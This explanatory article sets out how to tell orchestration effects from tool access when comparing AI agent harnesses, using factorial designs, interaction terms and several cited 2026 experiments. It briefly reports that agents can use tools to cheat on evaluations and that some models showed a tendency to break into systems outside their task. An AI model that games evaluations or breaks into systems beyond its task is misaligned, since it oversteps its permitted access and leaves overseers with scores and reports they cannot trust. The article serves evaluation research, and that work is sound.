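# How to separate orchestration quality from tool access when comparing AI agent harnesses

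## Models, harnesses, tools and orchestration

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, which engineers call the harness. On its own, the model takes in text and produces more text. To repair a program or search the web, it needs the harness to turn some of that text into actions, feed the results back and run the model again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses for programming. *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the spread of the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of engineering posts from the software company LangChain in early 2026. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". Some authors use "scaffold" only for what exists before a run begins, such as the instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for the software that executes the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler,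 Novelli and Floridi, 2026) drops the distinction because a running harness keeps reassembling the instructions, tool list and other parts of the scaffold.

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions for the term. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation during the task, give the model tools for perceiving and changing its surroundings, manage what enters and leaves the text the model sees, and impose controls such as limits and checks. A harness therefore includes both tools and control rules. People who compare harnesses often want to know whether the rules, or orchestration, get more tasks done, for example by planning first, checking the work or dividing it among several agents. If only one harness includes web search, comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration.

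### One coding task, step by step

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which an agent must fix a program that lets people log in with the password field left empty. Tests then check that the program rejects both empty and missing passwords. Suppose the harness is Codex. Bolin (2026) describes its loop in detail in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

Codex first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a closing message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and what to do with it. For the login flaw, the first call would probably be a shell command that lists the files. The call is only text, so nothing happens until Codex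 runs the command. Codex then appends the call and its output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the file names, and the next call opens the login code. Later calls edit the code, run the tests and, after a test fails on the missing password, edit the code again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

The model keeps no memory between these rounds. Its only information about the task is in the prompt, which the harness rebuilds each round and which grows with every command. Each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) for one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once the history passes a threshold. This is called compaction. If the shorter version leaves out the failed test, the agent may well declare the job finished.

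Codex largely lets the model decide when to stop. Other harnesses control more of the work with fixed rules. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes two loops. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, further copies rate the proposals, and only the top-rated one runs. On the login task, ReAct would apply the first edit the model wrote, while Triframe would choose among several. A harness could also run the tests itself after the model's closing message and send any failure back for another try. All of these loops could use the same shell and file editor, so an experiment can vary orchestration while the tools stay fixed.

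### The parts of a condition

A condition is a complete configuration that an experimenter scores and compares with another. It has six parts, which the experimenter can in principle change one at a time.

| Part | In the login task | A change to this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that writes each reply | Substitute a larger model |
| Tools | Shell, file editor, perhaps web search | Remove web search |
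| Orchestration | Rules for planning, delegating, retrying, checking, trimming context and stopping | Require a written plan before the first edit |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, attempts, time or money | Double the token limit |
| Environment | The code, the installed packages, the machine | Install a newer version of a library |
| Grader | The tests for empty and missing passwords | Add a test that ordinary logins still work |

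Gertler and colleagues divide the harness more finely, into eight components, and exclude the model's weights and the target environment. Two components, sandboxing and permissions, directly affect tool access. The sandbox determines which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, and the permission rules determine which actions need a person's approval first. Two conditions can therefore include the same shell tool but give the agent different access. For example, the agent can use the shell to download a published fix for the login flaw only if the shell has an open network connection.

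The distinction between tools and orchestration is not always clear. Codex's tool list includes `update_plan`, which the model uses to write and revise its own plan. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists starting and stopping sub-agents as tools, alongside file operations and web search. A workable rule is to classify a call by what it lets the model learn or change. The shell can return new facts about the code and can change the code, so it counts as a tool. `update_plan` only stores text that the model has just written, so it counts as orchestration. Starting a sub-agent with the same tools as its parent is also orchestration, but if only the sub-agent can search the web, starting it also widens tool access.

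The line between model and harness is not perfectly sharp either. Developers train some models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues point out, so changing the harness can also take a model away from the interface it was trained on.

Token budgets need separate attention because agent loops use tokens at different rates, and a shortage of tokens can be mistaken for a weakness of the harness. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens per task in every harness, then worried that Claude Code might need more than ReAct. A rerun at 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

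The grader can also favour one condition. Anthropic's login example includes, for illustration, a check that the agent called a file reader, a file editor and a test runner. An agent without a test runner would fail that check even if its repair were correct. Tools can also inflate a score. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warn that agents can use their tools to cheat on evaluations.

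### A formal definition

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a definition that keeps most of these parts under separate symbols. They write an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

A is the set of agents, which may have only one member. E is the environment they share, here the program with the login flaw. C is the communication topology, a list of which agents can send messages to which others. In a centralised system, C links one coordinating agent to each worker, and in a decentralised one it links every pair of agents. Ω is the orchestration policy, which sets how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether a coordinator can overrule a worker, whether memory lasts from one round of coordination to the next, and when the work stops.

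Each agent has four parts of its own, (Φ, 𝒜, M, π). Φ is the reasoning policy, normally the language model. M is the agent's memory, and π is the decision function, which takes the history so far and picks the next action. The action space 𝒜 is the set of actions π can pick from, and this is where the tools come in:

𝒜 = { ToolCall(t, θ) : t ∈ T, θ ∈ Θₜ }

In words, an action is a call to some tool t from the available set T, with settings θ that are valid for that tool. If T contains a shell and an editor, every action the agent can take is a shell command or an edit. One turn of the loop is then three short equations:

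αₜ = π(hₜ)  
oₜ = E(αₜ)  
hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ)

At step t, the agent chooses an action αₜ, such as "run the tests", based on the history hₜ. The environment returns an observation oₜ, such as "one test failed". The update function f appends both to the history, shortening it if it would overflow the context window. The next step starts from this updated history.

Adding web search to T enlarges the set of possible actions and lets the history include observations that no other call could have produced. Changing Ω or C does neither directly. It changes which parts of the system do what with the actions and information already available. If a comparison changes both T and Ω, we cannot tell from a single difference in scores how much each contributed.

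Kim and colleagues built this definition to compare single agents with teams, not to describe harnesses in general, so Ω mostly concerns coordination between agents. A single agent's rules for retrying or trimming its history fall under M and f instead, while "orchestration" in the broad sense covers all three. The tuple also has no symbol for the budget or the grader. Kim and colleagues treat the budget as something the experimenter must control, and they criticize earlier comparisons of agent teams for mixing different prompts, tools and budgets.

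### From one task to a score

Repairing one login function is weak evidence of an agent's ability, so evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of such tasks, each with its own grader. The widely used SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems from public Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often run several trials of each task. The pass rate is the share of trials that succeed. If an agent attempts 100 tasks three times each and succeeds in 180 of the 300 trials, its pass rate is 60%.

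A paper can defensibly report an agent's success rate in different ways, and the choice changes the number. An agent that succeeds on 75% of trials at a task will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and on all three about 42% of the time.

An ablation removes or adds one component and leaves the rest of the condition unchanged. To ablate web search, an experimenter reruns the whole benchmark without it, keeping the same model, loop, token limit and graders. If the experimenter also halves the token limit, the comparison has a confound, a second difference that could explain the change in scores. Confounds are easy to introduce by accident because adding a component usually changes other things too. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) lists extra guidance, extra spending on model calls, restrictions on what the agent may do and extra chances to repair mistakes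 as factors that can each affect success. A planning step for the login task could easily add both guidance and spending on model calls.

### Three questions asked of one score

People use the same pass rate to decide which model is better, which harness is better, and which product to use.

A comparison of models needs the same harness, tools and budget for each model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, so a rival that scored 50% would rank above it on the first figure and below it on the second. Even when models share a harness, the resulting ranking applies only to that harness. When Zhang and colleagues ran three closely matched models in three harnesses, each model came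 first once. The winners led by between 0.5 and 2.5 points on 100 tasks, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank.

An experimenter comparing harnesses holds the model fixed but must still decide whether the tools count as part of the harness. Gertler and colleagues include the tool interface among their harness components. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, treat tool access as an external condition and match tool permissions across harnesses. Both choices are reasonable, but they suit different questions. METR compared the harnesses as shipped and found no statistically significant difference. When its results were resampled, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex ahead of Triframe 14.5% of the time. But Codex also has a more sophisticated file editor and much more elaborate prompts, so the comparison can't show whether a good editor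 is making up for a worse loop.

Someone choosing a product does not need to separate the effects of the model, the loop and the tools, because they will get all three together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider a benchmark score well defined as it stands only when it is read as a measure of this whole combination. The test still has to resemble the intended use. METR's agents worked with no human input, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking in on the work, so METR's result is weak evidence of which one a programmer would prefer.

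Mixing up these questions leads to practical mistakes. Suppose a team adds a planner and a search tool to its agent, the pass rate rises by 15 points, and the whole gain came from search. If the team credits the planner, it will build more elaborate planners when it should have improved the search. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a comparison on general research questions, has a similar ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions in a ReAct loop and 84% in a harness with separate planning, acting and rating roles. The second harness also had a web search tool and a text editor, while the first had a different browsing tool and no editor, and Starace acknowledges that the contrast measures loop and tools jointly. Safety testers can misjudge what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts and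 tool access among the ways to draw out a model's full abilities, and a tester who leaves out an important tool may certify as harmless a model that is dangerous once someone supplies it. Testers can also misjudge what a model tends to do. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI reported that in one evaluation its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt. That comparison changed the harness and the instructions together, so it cannot show which of the two caused the drop.

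## Why giving tools to only some conditions confounds the result

Researchers often evaluate a new harness by comparing it with the bare model it runs, which answers each task in one reply. If the harness adds a shell, a written plan and a final check, the two conditions differ in both tools and orchestration.

### The two-by-two decomposition

Let Y(T,O) be the success rate of one model on a fixed set of tasks, averaged over enough runs to make chance variation negligible. T is 0 with tools off and 1 with tools on. O is 0 for plain orchestration and 1 for elaborate orchestration. The budget, environment and grader are the same in all four conditions. The comparison above measures only Y(0,0) and Y(1,1).

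Adding and subtracting Y(1,0), the score of a plain agent with tools, splits the gap into two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

The first bracket is the tool effect under plain orchestration, and the second is the orchestration effect with tools present. The experiment measures only the left-hand side. Y(1,0), the score of a plain agent with tools, cancels out of the right-hand side, so the result is compatible with any value of Y(1,0). Suppose the bare model scores 20% and the full agent 60%. If a plain agent with tools would have scored 25%, the elaborate orchestration adds 35 points. If it would have scored 65%, the orchestration lowers the score by 5 points and the team should remove it. Running more tasks makes the estimate of the 40-point gap more precise but doesn't help determine which case is true.

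In this invented example, all four cells are success rates in percent, and the effects are in percentage points.

| | Plain orchestration | Elaborate orchestration | Orchestration effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools off | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Tools on | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Tool effect | 35 | 36 | |

The naive gain is still 40 points, but orchestration adds only 5 with tools and 4 without. A team that credited its planner with the whole gain would overstate the planner's value eightfold. It could avoid this error by also running the plain agent with tools. The fourth condition is needed only to measure what orchestration adds without tools.

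The two-condition comparison is still useful to someone who will adopt the whole package. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable instructions for agents, Zhang (2026) calls the average difference between running with and without a package a total effect, and counts any extra tokens the package uses as part of it. The 40-point difference is a sound estimate of that effect, and the tools confound the result only when someone attributes the difference to planning.

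### Interaction

In the table, orchestration adds about the same amount with and without tools, so the analyst's choices hardly matter. In a second invented case, Y(0,0) = 20, Y(0,1) = 20, Y(1,0) = 55 and Y(1,1) = 67, so orchestration adds 12 points with tools and nothing without them. This is plausible if the orchestration is a final check that runs the tests, since a model without a shell can't run them.

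The interaction is the difference between the two orchestration effects:

I = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

It is 1 point in the first example and 12 in the second. Rearranging the terms shows that I is also the difference between the two tool effects, which is 47 − 35 in the second example. The total gain of 47 points there is therefore 35 from tools alone, 0 from orchestration alone, and 12 that appear only when both are present.

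No single figure gives the share of the gain due to orchestration, because the share depends on whether the analyst adds tools or orchestration first. If tools come first, orchestration accounts for 12 of the 47 points, or 26%. If orchestration comes first, it accounts for none. Averaging over the two orders gives 6 points, or 13%. This is a reasonable convention, and it equals orchestration's main effect in a factorial analysis, meaning its average effect over the settings of the other factors. But nobody who switches orchestration on will see a gain of 6 points, because the gain is 12 with tools and 0 without them.

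The problem also appears in measured data. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, asked a model to translate 400 theorems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They tested every combination of three tools. Without the third tool, a specialised translation model, the share of faithful translations was 19.75% with no tools, 33.00% with a search tool for looking up definitions, 61.25% with feedback from the Lean compiler, and 62.00% with both. Search raises the share by 13.25 points if it is added first but by only 0.75 if it is added after compiler feedback, so it accounts for either 31% or 2% of the joint gain. The interaction is −12.5 points, probably because the compiler's error messages also help the model work out missing names and types. Both factors here are tools, but the arithmetic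 would be the same if one were orchestration.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it, and its sign can too. In the first example, orchestration raises the success rate by 5 points with tools and 4 without, but the relative increase is larger without tools (a fifth, compared with an eleventh). Researchers who claim that orchestration and tools "reinforce each other" should state which scale they are using.

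### When one of the four conditions cannot exist

Some orchestration rules only apply when the model has tools. Without tools, a rule like "Retry a failed tool call up to three times" would never run even if it were switched on, so Y(0,1) would equal Y(0,0) by construction. It would be a mistake to report that zero effect as a finding about retries. Other rules, such as writing a plan first or producing five answers and taking a vote, still work without tools.

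It is sometimes debatable whether the cell is really empty. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues filled theirs with the score of a single reply because they reasoned that a loop with no tools reduces to ordinary text generation. But their full agent could take up to 24 steps, and a model with no tools could also spend 24 steps criticising and rewriting its own draft. The rise from 19.75% to 61.25% may therefore come partly from the extra steps. The rise from 33.00% to 62.00% is a cleaner estimate of what the compiler adds, because the agent runs in a loop in both conditions. That rise is still 29 points, so compiler feedback clearly matters. Their "agentic premium", which compares the full agent (60.5%) with single replies, has the problem described at the start of this section, because the full agent adds both tools and a loop.

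Intermediate conditions can fill part of the gap between a bare model and a working agent. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) adds them in three steps. The first adopts the prompt format for tool calls without supplying any tools, the second adds a dummy tool that the model can call but that does nothing, and the third makes the tool real. The dummy condition includes the loop and the call format but provides no useful information. A retry rule could run in that condition but could hardly help, because every retry would return the same empty result. The condition can still show how much overhead the loop and call format add.

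*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) uses a design that works with three cells. It tests whether a tool that a question doesn't require changes the model's answer. The model sees the same question without the tool, with the tool, and with the tool after an earlier call to it in the same conversation. No condition includes the earlier call without the tool, so the design can estimate the effect of having the tool in a fresh conversation and the effect of the earlier call while the tool is available, but not the interaction between them.

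For orchestration, the question that remains answerable is how much it adds given a stated tool set. Write t for a particular set, such as "a shell and a file editor". Then

Δ(t) = Y(t,1) − Y(t,0)

This requires no condition without tools, so it works even if no such condition could exist, but the answer holds only for the tool set t. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a retrieval tool that helps only when a summariser compresses its output. Removing the tool from the full system measures its contribution with the summariser present, but not without one. Similarly, a planner that adds 5 points to an agent with a shell might add more, or nothing, once the agent can also search the web.

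### Four meanings of "the same tools"

Δ(t) is an orchestration effect only if t is the same in both conditions. "The same" can mean at least four things, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the next.

| What is the same | How the next one can still fail |
|---|---|
| The registry, meaning the list of tools the harness declares | Both agents have a shell, but only one shell has the password for the code repository |
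| The reachable actions | Both agents can run the tests, but one harness passes on only the last ten lines of output |
| The information returned | Both harnesses pass on everything, but one divides the work between two agents and lets only one of them run the tests |
| The permissions of every role | Every agent may run the tests, but in one condition none of them does |

Two conditions can list the same tools even when the agents can't do the same things with them. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had coding agents make a change to a repository on GitHub, a site for hosting code. Some agents worked through the command line, and others used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which an outside service offers an agent a list of operations. In one configuration, a typing convention in a settings file caused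 the MCP server to start with the name of its credential instead of the credential itself. The harness still sent the model the full list of tools, and the model still called them, but GitHub refused every call. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure. After the team fixed the setting, the same configuration completed the task in all three attempts.

Different tool registries can also give agents nearly the same reachable actions. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with six such registries. The simplest contained only a shell. Another added tools for searching, viewing and editing files, all of which repackaged ordinary shell commands. A third replaced the shell with Python code, but shell-only agents could also do 97 of the 100 resulting actions that Xu and colleagues inspected. Each of the three models they tested solved a similar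 share of the 65 problems under all six registries.

That helps anyone comparing harnesses whose tool lists don't match exactly, but the registries did affect token use and consistency. Agents writing Python used 56% fewer tokens than agents with only a shell, with similar success. The weakest model solved 10.6% of problems in all five attempts with the repackaged tools, compared with 4.6% with the shell alone. If the experiment had imposed a tight token limit, the difference in token use could easily have become a difference in success.

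The same actions can also return different information. One of the six registries included a search tool that passed a plain-language question to a sub-agent, which ran ordinary shell searches and returned the passages it judged relevant. The main agent could have run those searches itself, but agents with the tool opened more relevant files and more irrelevant ones. Kim and colleagues guard against such differences by keeping tool interfaces and the structure of tool outputs the same for single agents and teams.

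Permissions are the easiest of the four to overlook, because a team as a whole can have the same tools as a single agent. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compares one agent that holds every tool with a team in which a coordinator can only delegate and each specialist holds the tools for its own field, so no team member can do everything the single agent can. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses one tool registry per benchmark for all its workflows but lets each workflow decide which role may use which tool. The paper states that its results describe complete configurations and don't isolate the effect of the number of agents.

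How to match tool access depends on the question. If the point of a team is that its members specialise, their restricted permissions are part of the orchestration under test, and giving every member the same permissions would remove what the experiment is meant to study. The experimenter should then match the actions each system as a whole can take and the information it gets back, and report the permissions as part of the change.

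### Tools available and tools used

Even when all four hold, one agent may ignore a tool that another relies on. Zhang's review separates five levels that people tend to conflate: whether the agent can see a tool, whether a search for tools ranks it highly, whether the agent loads or runs it, whether the agent acts on the result, and whether the task succeeds. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search a registry of 511 tools, the three strongest models found 87–88% of the tools that a reference solution required and called 81–83% of them. Two models that were almost identical on both measures differed by about 15% in task success.

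Agents may not use the tools they are given. In an early version of their experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues attached GitHub's MCP tools in 21 runs, and in six of those the agent finished the job through its shell without calling any of them. Instructing the agents to use the assigned interface made little difference. Removing the shell's credentials worked better, although in two of the 17 MCP runs with a record of tool calls, the agent still never used an MCP tool. They warn that without such checks, a comparison of interfaces measures "an unknown mixture".

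Counting only direct tool calls can miss some tool use. Fu and colleagues logged 116 direct calls to outside tools by their single agent over 127 tasks, and none by EvoAgent, a workflow that evolves its agents' prompts, under the same registry. But the logs also show 2,301 web requests for the single agent and 2,429 for EvoAgent, so EvoAgent was clearly using the web by a route that the first count missed.

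Dropping the runs in which the agent didn't use the tool biases the comparison, as Zhang shows. Suppose a search tool is useless, so an agent succeeds half the time with or without it, but the agent calls the tool only in runs that succeed, perhaps to confirm an answer it has already found. The runs that used the tool then have a success rate of 100%, against 50% for separate runs of the same tasks without the tool, so the tool appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. Using the same tasks in both conditions doesn't remove this bias, because the selection takes place among runs of a single task.

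Jarmak dropped one task from a comparison on Jarmak's own benchmark because it ran for 41 turns without a call to the tool under test, so both conditions had in effect received the same treatment. Dropping such tasks is compatible with keeping every run if the screening happens in advance. An experimenter can use pilot runs to find tasks on which agents tend to use the tool, fix the list, and then start afresh and keep every new run, whether or not the agent used the tool. This gives a fair estimate for tasks of that kind, but not for the whole benchmark.

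It also makes sense to keep the runs in which the model never called the tool, because a tool can affect a run without being called. Its description takes up space in the prompt and may change how the model approaches the task. Someone deciding whether to include the tool needs to know the total effect of making it available, which includes these changes.

### The objection that the boundary is arbitrary

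A sceptic could say that this comparison requires separating tools from orchestration, which nobody can do. Writing the tool descriptions, choosing which ones the model sees, and routing each call could count as part of either. If they are part of both, T and O are not separate factors and the two-by-two table is invalid.

The sceptic is right about some systems. *Progressive Skill Discovery* also tests a design in which the model starts with four general tools, then picks up a role and can call that role's tools. A router refuses all other calls. Because the router is a control rule that also determines which tools the agent can reach, replacing it changes both T and O. The same problem arises when agents have to find their tools. *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark on predicting failures in industrial machinery, has one mode that gives the agent the right tools mixed with some wrong ones, and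 another in which the agent must retrieve them from the full catalogue. The retrieval step could equally be called a limit on access or a test of orchestration. In the study by Alier Forment and colleagues, only one harness fetched tool descriptions on demand instead of sending them all with every request. It was the cheapest of the harnesses that supported MCP, but it differed from the others in many ways, and they decline to attribute the saving to on-demand fetching.

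These cases show that there is no one natural boundary between tools and orchestration that every experiment must respect. The comparison can still be valid, but the experimenter has to state what changed and keep everything else fixed. Suppose a harness consists of a shell, a set of tool descriptions, a router and a planner, and the experimenter runs it with and without the planner, changing nothing else. The difference in results is the effect of the planner given that shell, those descriptions and that router. It is the same whether the router is classed as a tool or as orchestration, because the boundary only affects what the result is called.

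Whether a component is classed as tool access or orchestration matters when people compare results. One laboratory might treat the search for tools as part of tool access, hold it fixed, and report an orchestration effect of 5 points. Another might treat it as orchestration, vary it along with the planner, and report 12 points. Both could be correct, but averaging them would be uninformative because they measure different things. This is a good reason to state which components count as orchestration alongside the reported effect.

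When a component changes both tool access and orchestration, an extra condition can sometimes separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues note that a semantic code search tool adds both a new capability, an index of the code by meaning, and a new interface, questions in plain language. They tested a plain-language search tool without the index, and agents still explored more than 11% more files with it than with the shell alone. Part of the benefit credited to the index may therefore come from the interface. The same approach would work for the router. Giving the single agent the router's restrictions without its role instructions would show how much of the difference remains. If no such condition is possible, researchers should report the router and its permissions as one package.

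Training creates a problem that declaring a boundary does not solve. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, notes that an agent whose tool is replaced with a simpler one may behave differently from an agent trained with the simpler tool from the start. The same presumably applies to orchestration, so Δ(t) will favor an elaborate harness if the model trained in it. The estimate is still correct for that model as trained, which is usually what someone choosing a harness for it needs. It is weaker evidence of how well the harness's rules would work for a model trained without them.

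## Experiments that switch tools on and off

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and dissolved minerals. Its 200 four-option multiple-choice questions ask for quantities that PHREEQC can compute. Without tools, a model answered in one reply, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. With tools, it could write an input file, run the simulator and read the output, and it had up to 24 steps to save a final answer.

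| Model | Better score without tools (%) | Simulator, outline of output (%) | Simulator, raw output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

The two simulator columns differ only in what a PHREEQC run returns to the model. In the outline version, the output goes to a file, and the model receives a list of section headings with line numbers and has to open the parts it needs. In the raw version, the model receives the output itself, with the middle removed if it exceeds 100,000 characters. With the outline version, the simulator raised the scores of the five stronger models by 15.0 to 41.5 points but lowered Gemini 3 Flash Preview's by 17.0.

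That difference matters a lot for the weaker models. GPT-5.1 gains 15.0 points with the outline and 24.5 with raw output. Three repeats of its outline run scored between 48.0% and 55.5%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Gemini loses 17.0 points with the outline but gains 6.5 with raw output. With the outline, it used up its steps looking through the output and left 150 of the 200 questions unanswered. Its loss is specific to one output format and one step limit, so it is poor evidence that simulators mislead weaker models.

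Even for the models that gained, the design doesn't quite isolate the effect of the simulator, because the tool condition also adds a loop, as in the Lean experiment. The written-reasoning condition partly addresses this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 140 times as much in that condition as when answering directly and gained 6 points, while GPT-5.1 wrote 29 times as much and lost 4, so extra reasoning is unlikely to explain gains of 40 points. A closer control would keep the loop and the file tools and remove only the command that runs PHREEQC.

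The averages also combine gains and losses. Each of the five stronger models answered between 10 and 32 questions correctly without tools but wrongly with the simulator. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues attribute these losses to how each model behaves in the tool loop, but lucky guesses are a simpler explanation for many of them. GPT-5.2 answered 55 questions correctly without tools. With the simulator, it answered 31 of those correctly (56%), close to its 54% score on all 200 questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding figures were 83% and 83.5%. Both agents did about as well on questions the model had answered correctly without tools as on the full set, so many of those earlier answers were probably guesses. The models' direct answers scored between 27% and 42%, and always choosing option A would have scored 31.5%.

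### Changing the task instead of the agent

*Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026) introduces DISSECT, a nine-task biosecurity benchmark that separates knowledge from tool use. It includes two pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair cover the same scientific content, but only one requires the model to run code. Some models scored close to the maximum without code and close to zero when they had to run it. The models' ranking could also change between versions. Two pairs are not much evidence, and the authors call the result preliminary.

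PHREEQC-MCQ-200 keeps the questions fixed and changes what the agent can do, so the difference in scores measures the value of tool access. In DISSECT, the task demands change while the science stays the same, so the difference shows how far a low score reflects trouble with code rather than ignorance of biology. This helps someone decide whether a model needs better tools or more training in biology, but it does not estimate how much an agent would lose without its tools, because the code version may simply be a harder task.

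Rankings can also change when only access changes. On the PHREEQC questions, GPT-5.4 scored lowest of the six models when answering directly and third-highest with the simulator and the outline. In DISSECT, code tools sometimes lowered scores on tasks that mainly required reasoning, and a tool interface could make a model refuse a question it would otherwise answer. The size and even the direction of a tool's effect can therefore differ between models and tasks.

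The choice of questions can inflate the measured effect of tools. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) first tested models without tools on images and video from operations. It then ranked the examples by how badly a panel of open models had done, and gave agents visual tools and a surgical reference library on a hard subset of 952. Tools helped mainly on tasks that depend on perception. This is a sensible stress test, but an experimenter who builds such a subset needs to run the models on it again without tools. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and the experimenter keeps only the questions it failed once, its recorded score on them is zero, but it would get about half right on a second attempt. A useless tool would then appear to add about 50 points. Ranking by a panel's average reduces this error, and rerunning the selected questions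 without tools removes it. Even then, the result applies only to questions that models find hard without tools.

### Splitting a tool effect into parts

Switching a tool on adds three things to a run: a description of the tool (its schema) with instructions for using it, the model's calls, and the results. Only the results contain anything the tool has found or computed, but all three can change the score.

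*Are Tools All We Need?* separates these effects with intermediate conditions, including the dummy tool. It calls the drop in performance caused by the tool-calling procedure the "tool-use tax". The table gives the share of correct answers on school mathematics problems, most of which had irrelevant or distracting sentences added. The tool was a calculator. In the last row, every call returned the correct final answer to the whole problem.

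| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tool | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-call prompt format, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Dummy tool | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calculator that returns the final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the prompt format lowered the score by 4.0 points and the calling procedure lowered it by 37.9, while the calculator's real output raised it by 27.8, for an overall loss of 14.1 points. The losses were much smaller on questions that required combining facts from several passages, between 0.6 and 2.5 points for the three models.

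The arithmetic is right, but "tax" is a doubtful name for the middle step. The prompt for the tool-using solver instructs the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and do none itself. If the dummy condition uses the same instruction, as the design implies, the model must leave the arithmetic to a tool that can't do any. Much of the 37.9-point loss could come from this contradiction. The prompts also differ in where they place the answer, which comes after the written calculation when the model has no tools but before the explanation in its final reply when it has them. A fairer test would match these instructions and let the model calculate for itself in every condition.

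The distracting sentences don't explain the loss either. With the calculator, GPT-4.1-mini lost 17.8 points on the original problems, compared with 14.1 on average. Both Qwen models also lost more on the original problems than on average.

The 27.8-point gain from real output also needs careful interpretation, because it is measured against a broken calculator. Of the problems that GPT-4.1-mini solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy, it had also solved 95.4% by written reasoning, so the calculator mostly restored answers that the dummy condition had lost. The last row of the table suggests that calling a tool can itself lower accuracy, since GPT-4.1-mini did worse with a tool that returned the final answer than with no tool. But a model that expects the result of one step may keep calculating with the number it receives, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect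 of calling either.

The same problem arises with schema-only controls, in which the model sees a tool's description but is not allowed to use it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested two models that could crop and enlarge parts of an image. Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.4% without the tool, 42.6% with only the schema and 42.2% with the tool. Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already trained it to use this tool, scored 53.0%, 40.0% and 61.2%. The tool therefore raises Qwen3-VL's score by 8.2 points compared with the no-tool baseline and by 21.2 points compared with the schema-only baseline. It lowers Qwen2.5-VL's score by 6.2 and 0.4 points respectively.

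A schema-only baseline keeps the prompts alike, but Ma and colleagues argue against it because forbidding a tool that the prompt describes is artificial, and recovering from that restriction shouldn't count as a benefit of the tool. They are right when the question is whether to give a model the tool, because the realistic alternative is a prompt that doesn't mention it. The schema-only condition is still a useful diagnostic. It shows that a model can do badly when its prompt describes a tool it can't use, which could well happen in practice if a server fails. But the 13.0 points that Qwen3-VL lost don't measure how much the schema hurts performance when the tool works.

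A different way to split the effect needs only two runs of the same questions, one with the tool available and one without. Ma and colleagues sort the questions by whether the model answered correctly without the tool and whether it called the tool when it could:

Tool effect = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

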